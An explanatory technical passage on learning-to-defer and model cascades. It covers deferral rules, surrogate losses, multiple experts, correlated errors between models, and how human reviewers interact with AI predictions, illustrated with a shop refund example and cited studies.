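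Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is always right. Then π(x) is 1, and the system should defer when η(x) is below 0.95, as before. If staff are right on 90% of cases of every kind, the threshold falls to 0.85. If their accuracy varies between kinds of case, no single threshold is right. Suppose the model has a 0.80 chance of being right about each of two parcels. Staff have a 0.98 chance of being right about the first and a 0.70 chance on the second, whose photos are blurred. The shop should defer the first parcel and keep the model's answer on the second, even though a perfect confidence score would be 0.80 for both.

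The loss from a wrong decision is the distance between the expert's advantage, π(x) − η(x), and κ. With κ = 0.05, keeping an answer when the advantage is 0.06 loses only 0.01, whereas keeping one when it is 0.30 loses 0.25. A learned rule can therefore be imprecise when the advantage is close to κ, as long as it finds the cases where the model is much worse than the expert.

### When confidence alone is enough

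Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a threshold on η(x) does as well as the optimal rule at every deferral rate if η(x) and η(x) − π(x) rank the cases in the same order. This holds when the expert is equally accurate on every case, or when the expert finds the same cases hard as the model does but loses less accuracy on them. For example, if the model's chances of being correct on three cases are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90 and the expert's are 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, the expert's advantage is 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, so the model's least certain case is the best one to defer.

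The condition applies to η(x), the model's true chance of being right, not to its score. Even with a perfect expert, a threshold on the score fails to defer the shop's wrong refunds, because they score 0.97 while η(x) is near zero. Thresholding can therefore fail because the score doesn't rank inputs by η(x), or because ranking them by η(x) doesn't rank them by the benefit of deferring. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested three cases with image classifiers. They plot the results but don't tabulate them, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

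In the first case, the second model is a specialist. Suppose a general model is right on 70 of 100 dog photos and 50 of 100 other photos, while a dog specialist is right on 95 of the dog photos and none of the others. The general model is less confident on the other photos, so a confidence threshold defers those first. Deferring all of them loses 50 correct answers, whereas deferring the dog photos would gain 25. In the experiment, the first model was trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the second on every image from 119 dog classes plus 100%, 4% or 2% of the remaining images. Thresholding the first model's confidence did about as well as comparing the two models' confidence when the second model was trained on 100% of the remaining images, but clearly worse at 4% and 2%.

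That comparison runs the second model on every image, so it saves no computation and only shows how much there is to gain. It can also pass an image to a model that is confidently wrong, because a specialist trained only on dogs was sometimes highly confident about images of other things. The paper therefore recommends training the rule on the probability that the second model gives to the correct label, which is low for such images even when the model is confident.

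Label noise is the second case. Jitkrittum and colleagues gave random labels to the training images in 0, 10 or 25 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes. Both models then did badly on those classes, and the first model had low confidence there, so a confidence threshold deferred images that the second model could not classify either. Learned rules left those images to the first model and did better over a wide range of deferral rates. The same happened on a set of images with real labelling errors and a noise rate of 60%.

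The third case is distribution shift. The models were trained on 500 images from each common class and 50 from each rare one, but the test set had equal numbers from every class. The larger model did better on rare classes, and the best learned rule deferred those images to it. The rule was fitted on held-out images, but the paper doesn't report whether these were balanced like the test set. If they were, the rule had already been fitted to the shifted class balance.

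### Fitting a rule to a finished model

A post-hoc rejector is a deferral rule that someone adds to a model without retraining it. The most direct version works as follows:

1. Run the model and the expert on labelled cases that neither saw in training.
2. Give each case a value z, which is 1 if only the expert is right, −1 if only the model is right, and 0 if both or neither are right.
3. Train a small network g to predict z from whatever is known before deferral, using squared error.
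4. Defer a new case when g(x) > κ.

This works because the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is the average of z for cases like x, which equals π(x) − η(x). The system can decide whether to defer a new case without the expert looking at it first. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that the learned rule's expected loss exceeds the optimal rule's by at most twice the root-mean-square error of g.

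Their network has two hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, and they trained it on 5,000 held-out images for CIFAR-100 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Even this small network overfit when the dog specialist had also trained on 8% of the other images. The specialist's advantage was then harder to predict, and the rule did much better on its training data than on new images. If the expert's errors can't be predicted at all, g can do no better than use the same π for every case, which makes the rule a confidence threshold again.

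The inputs to g matter more for confident errors. In these experiments they were the model's ten highest probabilities, the entropy of all its probabilities and the class it chose. A rule with these inputs can learn that one kind of answer is unreliable, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's "real" verdicts on portraits, which were wrong 21% of the time. But it could not distinguish a wrong refund for a television from a correct refund for a coat if the model gave both the same probabilities.

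### Training the model and the rule together

A model trained on its own is fitted to every case, including those the expert will handle. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population of two groups in which the expert is perfect on the larger one. The classifier can only draw a straight line between the classes, and no straight line separates them in both groups at once, so a classifier trained on everybody is likely to separate neither group well. If the deferral rule sends the larger group to the expert, the classifier can be fitted to the smaller group alone and separate its classes as well as a straight line can. The benefit should be greatest when the model is small or there is little training data.

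Some methods train a predictor that can abstain but has no expert to defer to. SelectiveNet (2019) is a network with one output for the answer and another that decides whether to keep it. Training lowers the average loss on kept answers while holding coverage near a target. Deep Gamblers (2019) treats the model's probabilities as bets and adds a reserve for the share left unbet. Its loss is −ln(o × q_y + q_r), where q_y is the share bet on the correct answer, q_r is the reserve and o is the payoff. With a payoff of 1.25, the best strategy is to bet nothing unless some answer has more than a 1/1.25 = 0.80 chance of being right.

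Neither method uses the expert's answers, so they can learn where the model is weak but not where the expert is strong. Both also learn when to abstain from the model's errors on the training data, where a large network may make very few. The abstention output then has few examples of the kind of confident errors the network makes on new cases.

Mozannar and Sontag use the expert's answers. They want to minimise the whole system's errors, which are the model's errors on kept cases plus the expert's on deferred ones. That total changes only when a decision flips, so a small change to the network's weights usually leaves it unchanged and gives training no direction to follow. They therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, also produces the optimal decisions.

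A system trained with an inconsistent surrogate loss can learn the wrong deferral rule however much data it has. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil et al., 2026) gives an example in which the system chooses an expert and also decides whether to get extra information for that expert. The first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it. The second has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The best decision is therefore to use the first expert without the information. A natural surrogate multiplies a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of information. In its exponential form, each expert's score is twice the square root of the product of that expert's two costs, and the system picks the expert with the lower score. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system picks the second,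 because the first expert's score includes the cost of using information that the system would never have chosen to get for that expert.

### "Defer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag gave the first consistent surrogate for problems with more than two classes. They add "defer" to the list of possible answers and use softmax to spread the probability over the longer list. The loss on a training case is

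−ln q_y − [1 if the expert is right, otherwise 0] × ln q_d

where q_y is the output for the correct answer and q_d the output for "defer". The first term rewards the right answer on every case, and the second rewards deferral whenever the expert is right.

Suppose that for some kind of parcel, "refund" is correct 60% of the time, "replace" 30% and "escalate" 10%, and staff are right 90% of the time. The average loss is then

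−(0.60 ln q_refund + 0.30 ln q_replace + 0.10 ln q_escalate + 0.90 ln q_d)

This expression is lowest when the outputs are proportional to the weights. The weights sum to 1.90, so the best outputs are 0.316, 0.158, 0.053 and 0.474. "Defer" has the highest output, so the system defers. In general, q_d is π/(1 + π), and the output for each answer is that answer's true chance divided by the same 1 + π. Comparing the outputs therefore gives the same decision as comparing the expert's chance with the best answer's chance, which is the optimal rule when there is no penalty for asking the expert.

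The difficulty comes in estimating the expert's accuracy from q_d. Rearranging the formula gives π = q_d/(1 − q_d), which correctly returns 0.474/0.526 = 0.90 for the parcels above. A perfect expert would give q_d = 0.5, and a fully trained network would never exceed that. But a real network is never fully trained, and softmax allows any output up to 1. An output of 0.6 implies an expert accuracy of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which is not a probability. The formula also magnifies small errors when q_d is near 0.5. Raising q_d from 0.45 to 0.50 raises the implied accuracy from 0.82 to 1.00.

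If deferring carries no penalty, an implied accuracy of 1.5 leads to the same decision as one of 1.0, so the overestimate does limited damage. It matters more when there is a penalty, because the decision then depends on how much better the expert is than the model. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 and the outputs are 0.45 for "refund", 0.50 for "defer" and 0.05 for the other answers combined. The implied chances of being right are 0.90 for the model and 1.00 for the staff. The difference of 0.10 exceeds the penalty, so the shop defers. If the staff's true accuracy is 0.92, the difference is only 0.02, and the shop should have kept the model's answer.

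*Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (Verma and Nalisnick, 2022) replaces the shared softmax with separate yes-or-no predictions of whether each answer, such as "refund" or "replace", is correct and whether the expert is right. Each prediction has its own score, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns into a probability, so the estimate of the expert's accuracy always lies between 0 and 1. That estimate can still be wrong. It could be 0.95 where the expert is right 70% of the time. The answers' probabilities also need not sum to 1. "Refund" could get 0.9 and "replace" 0.7, which makes it unclear what to compare with the expert's 0.85.

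Later losses are designed to keep the advantages of both forms. Cao and colleagues' asymmetric softmax gives the answers probabilities that sum to 1 and keeps the expert's estimate between 0 and 1. Consistency assumes a model that can represent any rule, so other work seeks a second guarantee for models of limited flexibility. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) study this guarantee in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*. If some model of the chosen type would make no errors together with the expert, minimising the surrogate should find such a model. The softmax and one-versus-all losses both lack this property, but Mao, Mohri and Zhong prove that a loss proposed in 2023 has both guarantees, and they introduce a wider family that does too. The second guarantee is of little use for a group on which the expert is right 90% of the time and the model can't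 do better, because no error-free system exists there.

### Several experts

With several experts, the optimal rule compares the model with the expert most likely to be right on the case. The softmax loss extends easily to this setting, with one "defer" output for each expert, but an error in one expert's output then distorts the accuracy estimates for the others. Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, show that each expert's implied accuracy is its "defer" output divided by 1 minus the sum of all the "defer" outputs. Suppose two experts are right 90% and 60% of the time. The ideal outputs are 0.36 and 0.24, and dividing each by 0.40 recovers the two accuracies. If the network outputs 0.30 for the second expert instead of 0.24, the divisor falls to 0.34. The second expert's implied accuracy rises to 0.88 and the first's to 1.06, even though the network's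 output for the first expert was exactly right. The one-versus-all form avoids this because it estimates each expert's accuracy separately.

In *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) found a further problem, which is that training with the softmax loss gives extra weight to cases that tend to be easy. Each expert who gets a case right adds another term to the loss, so a case that six of eight experts get right has seven times the weight of an ordinary case. A 2026 loss called PiCCE rewards only the correct expert with the highest score, but it lowers the scores of the other correct experts. In a synthetic test with a rare specialist, PiCCE never chose the specialist on the cases meant to reveal this problem, while their own method chose the specialist with a probability of 0.994.

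That method trains an ordinary softmax classifier for the answers and a separate yes-or-no estimate for each expert, then compares them. The table gives whole-system accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the experts were simulated and largely duplicated one another. "Total probability" is a 2025 loss that rewards probability assigned to any correct choice, whether an answer or an expert, without ranking the experts.

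| Method | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Classifier with no deferral | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax | 86.0% | 82.7% | 78.3% |
| Total probability | 70.3% | 70.3% | 70.3% |

Three of the four learned rules in the table made the system less accurate than the classifier alone, and the best one improved it by about one percentage point. On a second task, predicting forest types from map data with five models as experts, separate estimates gave a system accuracy of 93.4%, compared with 94.1% for the classifier inside that system. If both figures cover all test cases, deferring lowered the accuracy, even though a perfect choice among the experts would have beaten the best single expert by 9.8 points.

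Using separate estimates also revives the approach that Mozannar and Sontag criticised, in which the classifier learns without regard to what the expert can do. The two papers cover different conditions. A small classifier gains by leaving some cases to the expert, while a classifier that is already accurate has little to gain and can lose a lot when many experts distort its training.

### A group of confident errors

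Suppose the shop's model gives 1,000 answers a score of 0.97. Of these, 100 concern electronics, where the model is right 60% of the time. On the other 900, it is right 96% of the time. Staff are right 90% of the time in both groups. All 1,000 answers have the same score, so a threshold can only keep or defer them together. A learned rule that uses the product type can estimate staff accuracy minus model accuracy for each group, which is 0.30 for electronics and −0.06 for the rest.

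| Rule | Deferrals | Expected errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold that keeps all 1,000 | 0 | 76 | 1,520 |
| Threshold that defers all 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Learned rule | 100 | 46 | 1,020 |

The learned rule cuts the expected errors on electronics from 40 to 10. It can do this without identifying which 40 answers are wrong, because staff make fewer errors on the group as a whole.

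This result depends on features that identify the group, enough training examples from the group, and the expert's answers to cases where the model was confident.

Without the product type, the rule can only learn the average advantage over all 1,000 cases. The model is right on 92.4% of them, so the average advantage is 0.90 − 0.924 = −0.024 and the rule defers nothing. The 40 errors go through, as they did with the threshold. If electronics made up half the cases, the average advantage would be 0.12 and the rule would defer everything, including 500 cases on which the model is better than the staff. The total cost would be 3,000, compared with 1,900 for a rule that uses the product type. Less obvious features, such as the case's text, the photos or the model's hidden states, could also work, provided they differ between the group and the rest.

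If the training data contain no electronics, the rule must extrapolate from other answers with a score of 0.97. Because 96% of those answers are right, it will probably keep the electronics answers too. A few examples are not enough either. In a training set of 5,000, a group that makes up 1% of cases supplies 50. If the model and staff make their mistakes independently, 50 cases would put the staff's advantage between about 0.14 and 0.46 with 95% confidence, which is enough to justify deferral. A group that makes up 0.1% would supply only five cases and widen the range to between −0.20 and 0.80, so a flexible rule could easily learn the wrong decision, as the overfitted dog rule did.

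Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, depend on the same condition, but they change the model's confidence instead of adding a rule. They train a classifier further to spread its probability evenly over the options on validation cases it got wrong, while still rewarding correct answers on the others. For electronics, this would push confidence down on 40% of the cases and up on 60%. If nothing distinguishes the wrong cases from the right ones, confidence should settle lower for the whole group, and a threshold could then defer it. On four data sets with shifted test cases, the method did better than six alternatives, and its AUROC was higher than that of a five-network ensemble on three of the four. Their analysis requires the collected errors to resemble the ones the model will make in use, so errors on clothing would do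 little to lower its confidence about televisions.

The requirement for expert answers is the easiest to overlook, because an ordinary deferral system does not collect them for the high-confidence cases where they matter. Staff see only the cases that score below the threshold. A rule trained on those cases learns how the model and staff compare when the model is unsure, but the data contain no evidence about electronics cases scored at 0.97, and collecting more of the same data does not help.

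Sometimes the shop later learns the correct answer to a kept case, perhaps because the customer complains, but not what the staff would have said. It can then find that the model is right on only 60% of electronics, but it has to assume how accurate the staff would be. If it assumes their usual 90% but they are right on only 55%, because the fault doesn't show in the photos, deferring all 100 electronics cases raises the expected errors from 40 to 45.

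The remedy is to also send staff a random share of the confident cases. If they review 5%, each reviewed case can count 20 times in training, so that the sample represents all the confident cases. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* analyses this kind of weighting for information too expensive to buy for every training case. The weighted loss is right on average as long as every case has some known chance of selection, but its estimates become noisier as the share falls. The paper reduces the noise by using an outcome available for every labelled case. In the shop's case, the model might be wrong on 20% of cases, and the reviewed sample might show that staff err on 10% of the cases the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. The staff's overall error rate would then be 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20.

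Someone also has to establish the correct answer independently of the staff. If the shop records the staff's decision as correct, staff appear to be right every time and z can never be −1. The rule will then defer too many of the cases where staff and model disagree, and when both make the same mistake, it will count as a success for both.

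## Deferring to a model or person who makes the same mistakes

Deferring a case corrects an error only when the model is wrong and the second decision-maker is right. If the model is right and the second decision-maker is wrong, deferring introduces an error. If both are right or both are wrong, deferring adds work without changing whether the decision is correct.

### Counting shared errors

Suppose the shop's model is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and a larger model is right on 900. Their errors could overlap in many ways, including these three.

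| Errors | Both right | Only the shop's model right | Only the larger model right | Both wrong | Accuracy with perfect deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 720 | 80 | 180 | 20 | 98% |
| Partly shared | 760 | 40 | 140 | 60 | 94% |
| Shared as far as possible | 800 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 90% |

A perfect rule would defer exactly the cases that only the larger model gets right. As the two models' errors overlap more, this rule's gain over the shop's model falls from 18 percentage points to 10, although neither model's accuracy changes. In the last row, the cascade can't be more accurate than the larger model, so deferral can only save money. Overlap reduces only the benefit of choosing the right cases to defer. Deferring a random half of the cases gives 85% accuracy in every row.

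Two subtractions give the gain for any rule:

- gain over the first model alone = (deferred cases only the second gets right) − (deferred cases only the first gets right)
- gain over the second model alone = (kept cases only the first gets right) − (kept cases only the second gets right)

The system keeps confident errors, so they belong to the second line. They make the cascade worse than the larger model only if the larger model would have avoided them. If both models answer "refund" for every damaged television, keeping those cases is no worse than deferring them, but no threshold lets the cascade correct the errors.

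### A pre-registered test with a small model

Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to read reports of randomised trials and say whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it or made no significant difference. Li then deferred the small model's least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a larger model with no training on the task, and preregistered this test as a secondary analysis. The following counts for the 1,218 test questions come from the published figures.

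| | Gemma right | Gemma wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 1,029 | 100 |
| Small model wrong | 37 | 52 |

Both models were wrong on 52 questions, compared with about 11 if their errors were independent. Gemma was right on 91% of the questions that the small model got right, but on only 42% of those the small model got wrong.

| Deferred | Accuracy, least confident first | Accuracy, random deferral |
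|---|---|---|
| None | 92.69% | 92.69% |
| 10% | 93.35% | 92.18% |
| 20% | 91.71% | 91.66% |
| 30% | 89.66% | 91.14% |
| 50% | 87.68% | 90.11% |

Deferring 10% of the answers produced eight more correct answers, which could be due to chance. A perfect deferral rule would have reached 95.73% accuracy. For a related model trained on more articles, deferring at the same rate lowered accuracy from 94.09% to 92.94%. A deferral rule trained on labelled outcomes did no better than the confidence score.

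The small model's confidence was nevertheless a good guide to its own errors. The least confident 20% of its answers contained 64 of its 89 errors. But on those 243 questions, the small model got 179 right and Gemma got only 167. Any reviewer who got more than 74% of them right would have improved the result, so the same confidence score could work well for deferring to a person.

### Scores that predict both models' errors

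At 30% and 50%, deferring the least confident answers did worse than deferring at random. A formula from Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, explains how this can happen. Let a₁ and a₂ be the two models' accuracies. Let AUROC₁ be the AUROC of the first model's score for its own answers, and let AUROC₂ measure how well the same score ranks the cases the second model gets right above those it gets wrong. Averaged over all deferral rates, the gain over random deferral is

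a₁(1 − a₁)(AUROC₁ − 0.5) − a₂(1 − a₂)(AUROC₂ − 0.5)

Suppose the two models have accuracies of 80% and 90%, and AUROC₁ is 0.80. The first term is then 0.16 × 0.30 = 0.048. If the score does not predict the second model's errors, AUROC₂ is 0.50 and the average gain over random deferral is 4.8 percentage points. If it predicts both models' errors equally well, the second term is 0.09 × 0.30 = 0.027 and the gain falls to 2.1 points. In Li's test, a(1 − a) was 0.068 for the small model and 0.109 for Gemma, so a score that predicted both models' errors equally well would do worse on average than random deferral.

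Bouchard tested this with simulated scores for eight language models on five benchmarks. Every score had an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting whether the current model was correct. Allowing a third model in the cascade raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.1 points on four of the five benchmarks when the scores reflected only the current model's correctness. It didn't help on any benchmark when the scores also reflected how hard the question was for the other models. A score's AUROC for the current model's correctness therefore can't show how much a cascade will gain from using that score.

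### Shared errors among the most confident verdicts

Developers often use a language model to grade other models' answers against a list of criteria. A cheap decision model could grade first and defer uncertain verdicts to a language model. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider. The fallbacks were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, all fast, low-priced language models.

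Every judge assessed the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human ratings and divided into nine panels. Two panels use yes-or-no questions, one about chemistry answers (RiceChem) and the other about health advice from chatbots (HealthBench). The other seven mostly use rating scales. Three of them cover essays by language learners (ELLIPSE), general assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) and long answers to questions (LFQA), and four cover conversations.

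Jev's confidence ranked its verdicts moderately well on six of the seven rating panels, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.70. On the essays, the AUROC was 0.49, no better than chance.

The study then counted how often the language models repeated Jev's wrong answers. Judges that all grade a little harshly would often agree by coincidence, so the study estimated the rate of repetition to expect from this alone, using how often each language model gave the same answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. On every rating panel, repeated errors were most common in Jev's highest confidence band, where 81% to 93% of the language models' verdicts on Jev's errors repeated the error, compared with an expected 34% to 64%.

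For the 12 most confident errors on each rating panel, 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's answer, compared with an expected 50.3%. A cascade keeps these errors, but deferring them would have corrected them at most 4% of the time. The repetition rate stayed between 95% and 97% when the language models reasoned for longer and when they were replaced by more expensive models from the same companies. For the Decider, the rate was 86.5%.

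Some of these errors may be reasonable judgements. On panels with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on pairs where the raters disagreed. The study used the raters' rounded average as the right answer, so it could count an interpretation as wrong even if all the judges and some of the raters shared it.

Rao and Callison-Burch combined the recorded verdicts into cascades and compared each with the best single judge on its panel. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the largest gain for a cascade starting with Jev was 1.5 percentage points, on HealthBench. On six of the nine panels, the cascade did worse than the best single judge, by 0.1 to 7.3 points. The 7.3-point loss is weak evidence about shared errors, because the best judge on that panel was Jev with a different question format, which the cascade didn't use.

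The cascades did save money. On seven panels, a cascade that matched the best language model cost less than half as much. Cascades starting with the Decider also gained little accuracy, but mainly because the Decider was already the best single judge on six panels. On the essays, the Decider was right on 47.1% of the pairs and Gemini on 29.8%. Gemini was right on only 9.4% of the pairs the Decider got wrong, so even a perfect deferral rule could add only 5 points. The cascade beat Gemini by 17.4 points on the essays, but that comparison is misleading because the Decider alone did even better.

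### When more deferral lowers accuracy

Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested cascades made only of decision models. The models checked 9,852 items for five types of error: false facts, fabricated facts, conflicts with a source text, internal contradictions and failures to follow instructions. For each type, the most accurate decision model went first and could defer to the second and third best. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on items with the error and the accuracy on items without it.

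For the first three types, the best cascade was 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than its first model. Accuracy peaked when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of items, then declined. For internal contradictions, every deferral rate above zero lowered accuracy, and for instructions the best gain was 0.7 points. A decline at high deferral rates is unsurprising because each deferral went to a model that was less accurate overall. The gains show that a weaker model can be more accurate on items where the stronger one has low confidence.

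Error overlap helps to explain the difference between types. The study measured it with the Jaccard index, the number of items both models get wrong divided by the number at least one gets wrong. The index for the Decider and GPT-6 Sol was 0.13 for conflicts with a source and 0.50 for internal contradictions. The published error rates imply that GPT-6 Sol was right on about 70% of the Decider's errors for source conflicts and 36% for internal contradictions. For source conflicts, the Decider's errors were mostly misses and GPT-6 Sol's were mostly false alarms, although the two had almost the same balanced accuracy (82.7%). GPT-6 Sol was not part of the cascades, but for internal contradictions the Decider's errors overlapped even more with those of the other decision models, at 0.51 to 0.57.

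### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Trying many thresholds on the test cases and reporting the best one will usually overstate the gain, because some thresholds do well there by luck. Rao and Callison-Burch report such results, as do Liu and colleagues, but both teams also repeat the comparison with cross-fitting, choosing the threshold on one part of the data and measuring accuracy on another. The table gives gains in percentage points for selected tasks.

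| Study | Task | Threshold chosen on test cases | Threshold chosen on other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev first | HealthBench | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev first | HelpSteer2 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch, Jev first | RiceChem | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | False facts | +3.3 | +2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | Fabricated facts | +1.9 | +1.7 |
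| Liu and colleagues | Conflicts with a source | +1.9 | +1.6 |
| Liu and colleagues | Failures to follow instructions | +0.7 | +0.4 |

In the first study, the largest drop for a cascade starting with Jev is 2.1 points, on one of the conversation panels, which is more than the best gain on separate data. Part of the drop comes from also choosing the fallback and the best single judge on separate data. In the second study, the cascades keep most of their advantage over their first model, but it becomes uncertain whether they beat GPT-6 Sol. Their advantage over GPT-6 Sol was statistically significant for two types of error when the rates were chosen on the test items, but for none with cross-fitting. Those results are still slightly optimistic, because Liu and colleagues chose the models and their order using all the data.

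### Where a second model helps

The strongest evidence for cascades comes from Bouchard, who chose models and thresholds on half of the questions and tested them on the other half, over 50 random splits. Across five benchmarks and nine confidence scores, cascades of up to two models were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models didn't improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 percentage points.

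These gains are consistent with the small ones for Jev because the baselines differ. Bouchard's single model had to fit the budget, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch compared each cascade with the most accurate judge at any price. Part of Bouchard's gain also doesn't depend on having a useful score. Suppose one model costs $1 per 1,000 questions, a better one costs $10, and an operator can spend $6. An operator limited to one model must use the cheap one, but a cascade can improve accuracy by sending some questions to the better one, even if it picks them at random.

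*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that Jev's and GPT-6's errors overlapped less where Jev was unsure. When Jev gave its verdict a probability below 0.6, GPT-6 was right on 63 of the 96 verdicts that Jev got wrong. A threshold of 0.9 would keep 3,744 verdicts and defer 1,106. Jev's kept verdicts were wrong 2.1% of the time on RewardBench and 6.5% on JudgeBench. GPT-6's error rates at the same confidence level were 3.5% and 2.0%. Whether a cascade with Jev improves accuracy therefore seems to depend on the grading task.

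Disagreement between models can also be the signal for deferral. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) runs two cheap models, accepts their answer if they agree, and otherwise consults a panel of four. This matched the accuracy of using the full panel on every problem, while consulting it on 3% of problems in an easy mathematics set and 60% to 70% in the hardest sets. But when the two models agreed, the full panel reached the same answer, including any wrong answer they all shared. The method therefore saves money, but the result doesn't show that agreement is reliable.

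If the questions in the 1,000-case example have only two possible answers, two wrong answers always match. With independent errors, the models agree on 740 cases and are right on 97% of those. With errors shared as far as possible, they agree on 900 cases and are right on 89% of those, so their agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that operators should expect considerable overlap between models' errors. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Choosing models from different companies therefore does not guarantee different errors.

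Disagreement is still useful because it identifies cases where at least one model may be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports that a second model, tried only to save money, exposed a wrong translation that the researchers' checks had accepted. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026), a measure of disagreement between two models predicted failures better than the first model's token entropy did, with an AUROC of 0.77 versus 0.72 on one mathematics set and 0.85 versus 0.82 on another. The cross-model probe described earlier uses the same idea with the second model's hidden states.

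*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a cascade of judges whose accepted verdicts are guaranteed to agree with human preferences at least as often as the user specifies. The cheapest judge goes first. The system accepts its verdict if its confidence meets a threshold chosen on labelled cases, and otherwise passes the case to a stronger judge. On part of Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80% agreement. The cascade guaranteed more than 80% agreement while giving a verdict on almost 80% of the cases, even with models as small as Mistral-7B among its judges.

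Shared errors reduce coverage but do not invalidate the guarantee, as with a certified threshold for a single model. This guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of the questions the system answers, whereas the one proved for Conformal Cascade limits them as a share of all questions.

### Deferring to clinicians

People don't share a language model's training data, so their errors may overlap less with the model's. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) designed CoDoC to exploit this in medical diagnosis by deferring cases to clinicians where they complement the AI system. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, cite it as evidence that deferral can make diagnosis more accurate and efficient.

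Strong and colleagues' own system gives the reviewer guidance with each deferred case. A 13-billion-parameter language model reads reports of spinal scans and looks for three kinds of narrowing at six levels of the spine. It writes a probability and the main reason for and against the diagnosis. A small classifier then computes a second probability from the model's hidden states. The system defers the cases where the classifier's probability is closest to 0.5 and uses the average of the two probabilities as the model's prediction.

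The 20 participants in the pilot study were researchers with biomedical backgrounds, and none specialized in spinal disorders. Each judged the 30 most uncertain of 540 test cases. When a participant's answer differed from the model's, they saw the model's guidance and could change their answer. Otherwise, they moved on to the next case. Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong.

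This design could not correct shared errors, because participants saw no guidance when they gave the same wrong answer as the model. The pilot also used only the model's least certain predictions, so it doesn't show how people respond when the model is confident but wrong.

### Whether reviewers stay independent

Researchers often estimate the value of deferral by collecting separate decisions from people and from an AI system, then calculating what each combination would have achieved. This assumes that people decide the same way when they know about the AI system. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested that assumption with images from conservation work and found it false. People were significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI system had deferred the case but not what it had predicted.

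*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw every AI prediction with those who saw only the predictions the system judged helpful. Inaccurate predictions made treatment decisions worse, and withholding them undid part of the harm. But clinicians who were told that the system had abstained missed significantly more conditions. They may have taken an abstention to mean that nothing was wrong, though the result alone doesn't establish this.

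Both experiments suggest hiding the model's answer on deferred cases, but neither settles what to tell reviewers about the deferral itself. The model's answer could be most harmful when it is confident and wrong. Suppose the shop's model is wrong on 40 of 100 electronics cases, and staff working alone would correct 36 of those. If seeing "refund, 97%" leads them to accept the model's answer in a third of those 36, they correct only 24, and the errors they share with the model rise from 4 to 16.

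The same influence can distort the data for a learned deferral rule. If staff record their decisions after seeing the model's answer, their measured accuracy will be too high where the model is right and too low where it is wrong. Staff who review the random sample of confident cases should therefore record their own answers before seeing the model's.

### What to measure before choosing a second decision-maker

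An operator can compare candidates on one set of labelled cases, which both the model and each candidate answer independently.

1. Count the cases that both get right, that only one gets right and that both get wrong. Do this separately for the answers the system would keep and those it would defer.
2. Compare the candidate's accuracy on the model's errors with its accuracy elsewhere. A candidate that is 90% accurate overall but right on only 40% of the model's errors will correct few of them.
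3. Measure how well the model's confidence predicts the candidate's errors as well as its own. If it predicts both, deferral sends the candidate the cases it finds hardest.
4. Choose the threshold on part of the data, then use the rest to compare the system with the model alone and with the candidate alone.

Even a large sample may contain few cases in which deferring changes whether the answer is correct. Suppose deferring 100 cases corrects 14 errors and introduces 6. If deferral made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time, so the operator needs more cases before relying on the gain. The net gain must also exceed the loss from deferring, which equals five errors per 100 deferred cases under the losses used earlier.

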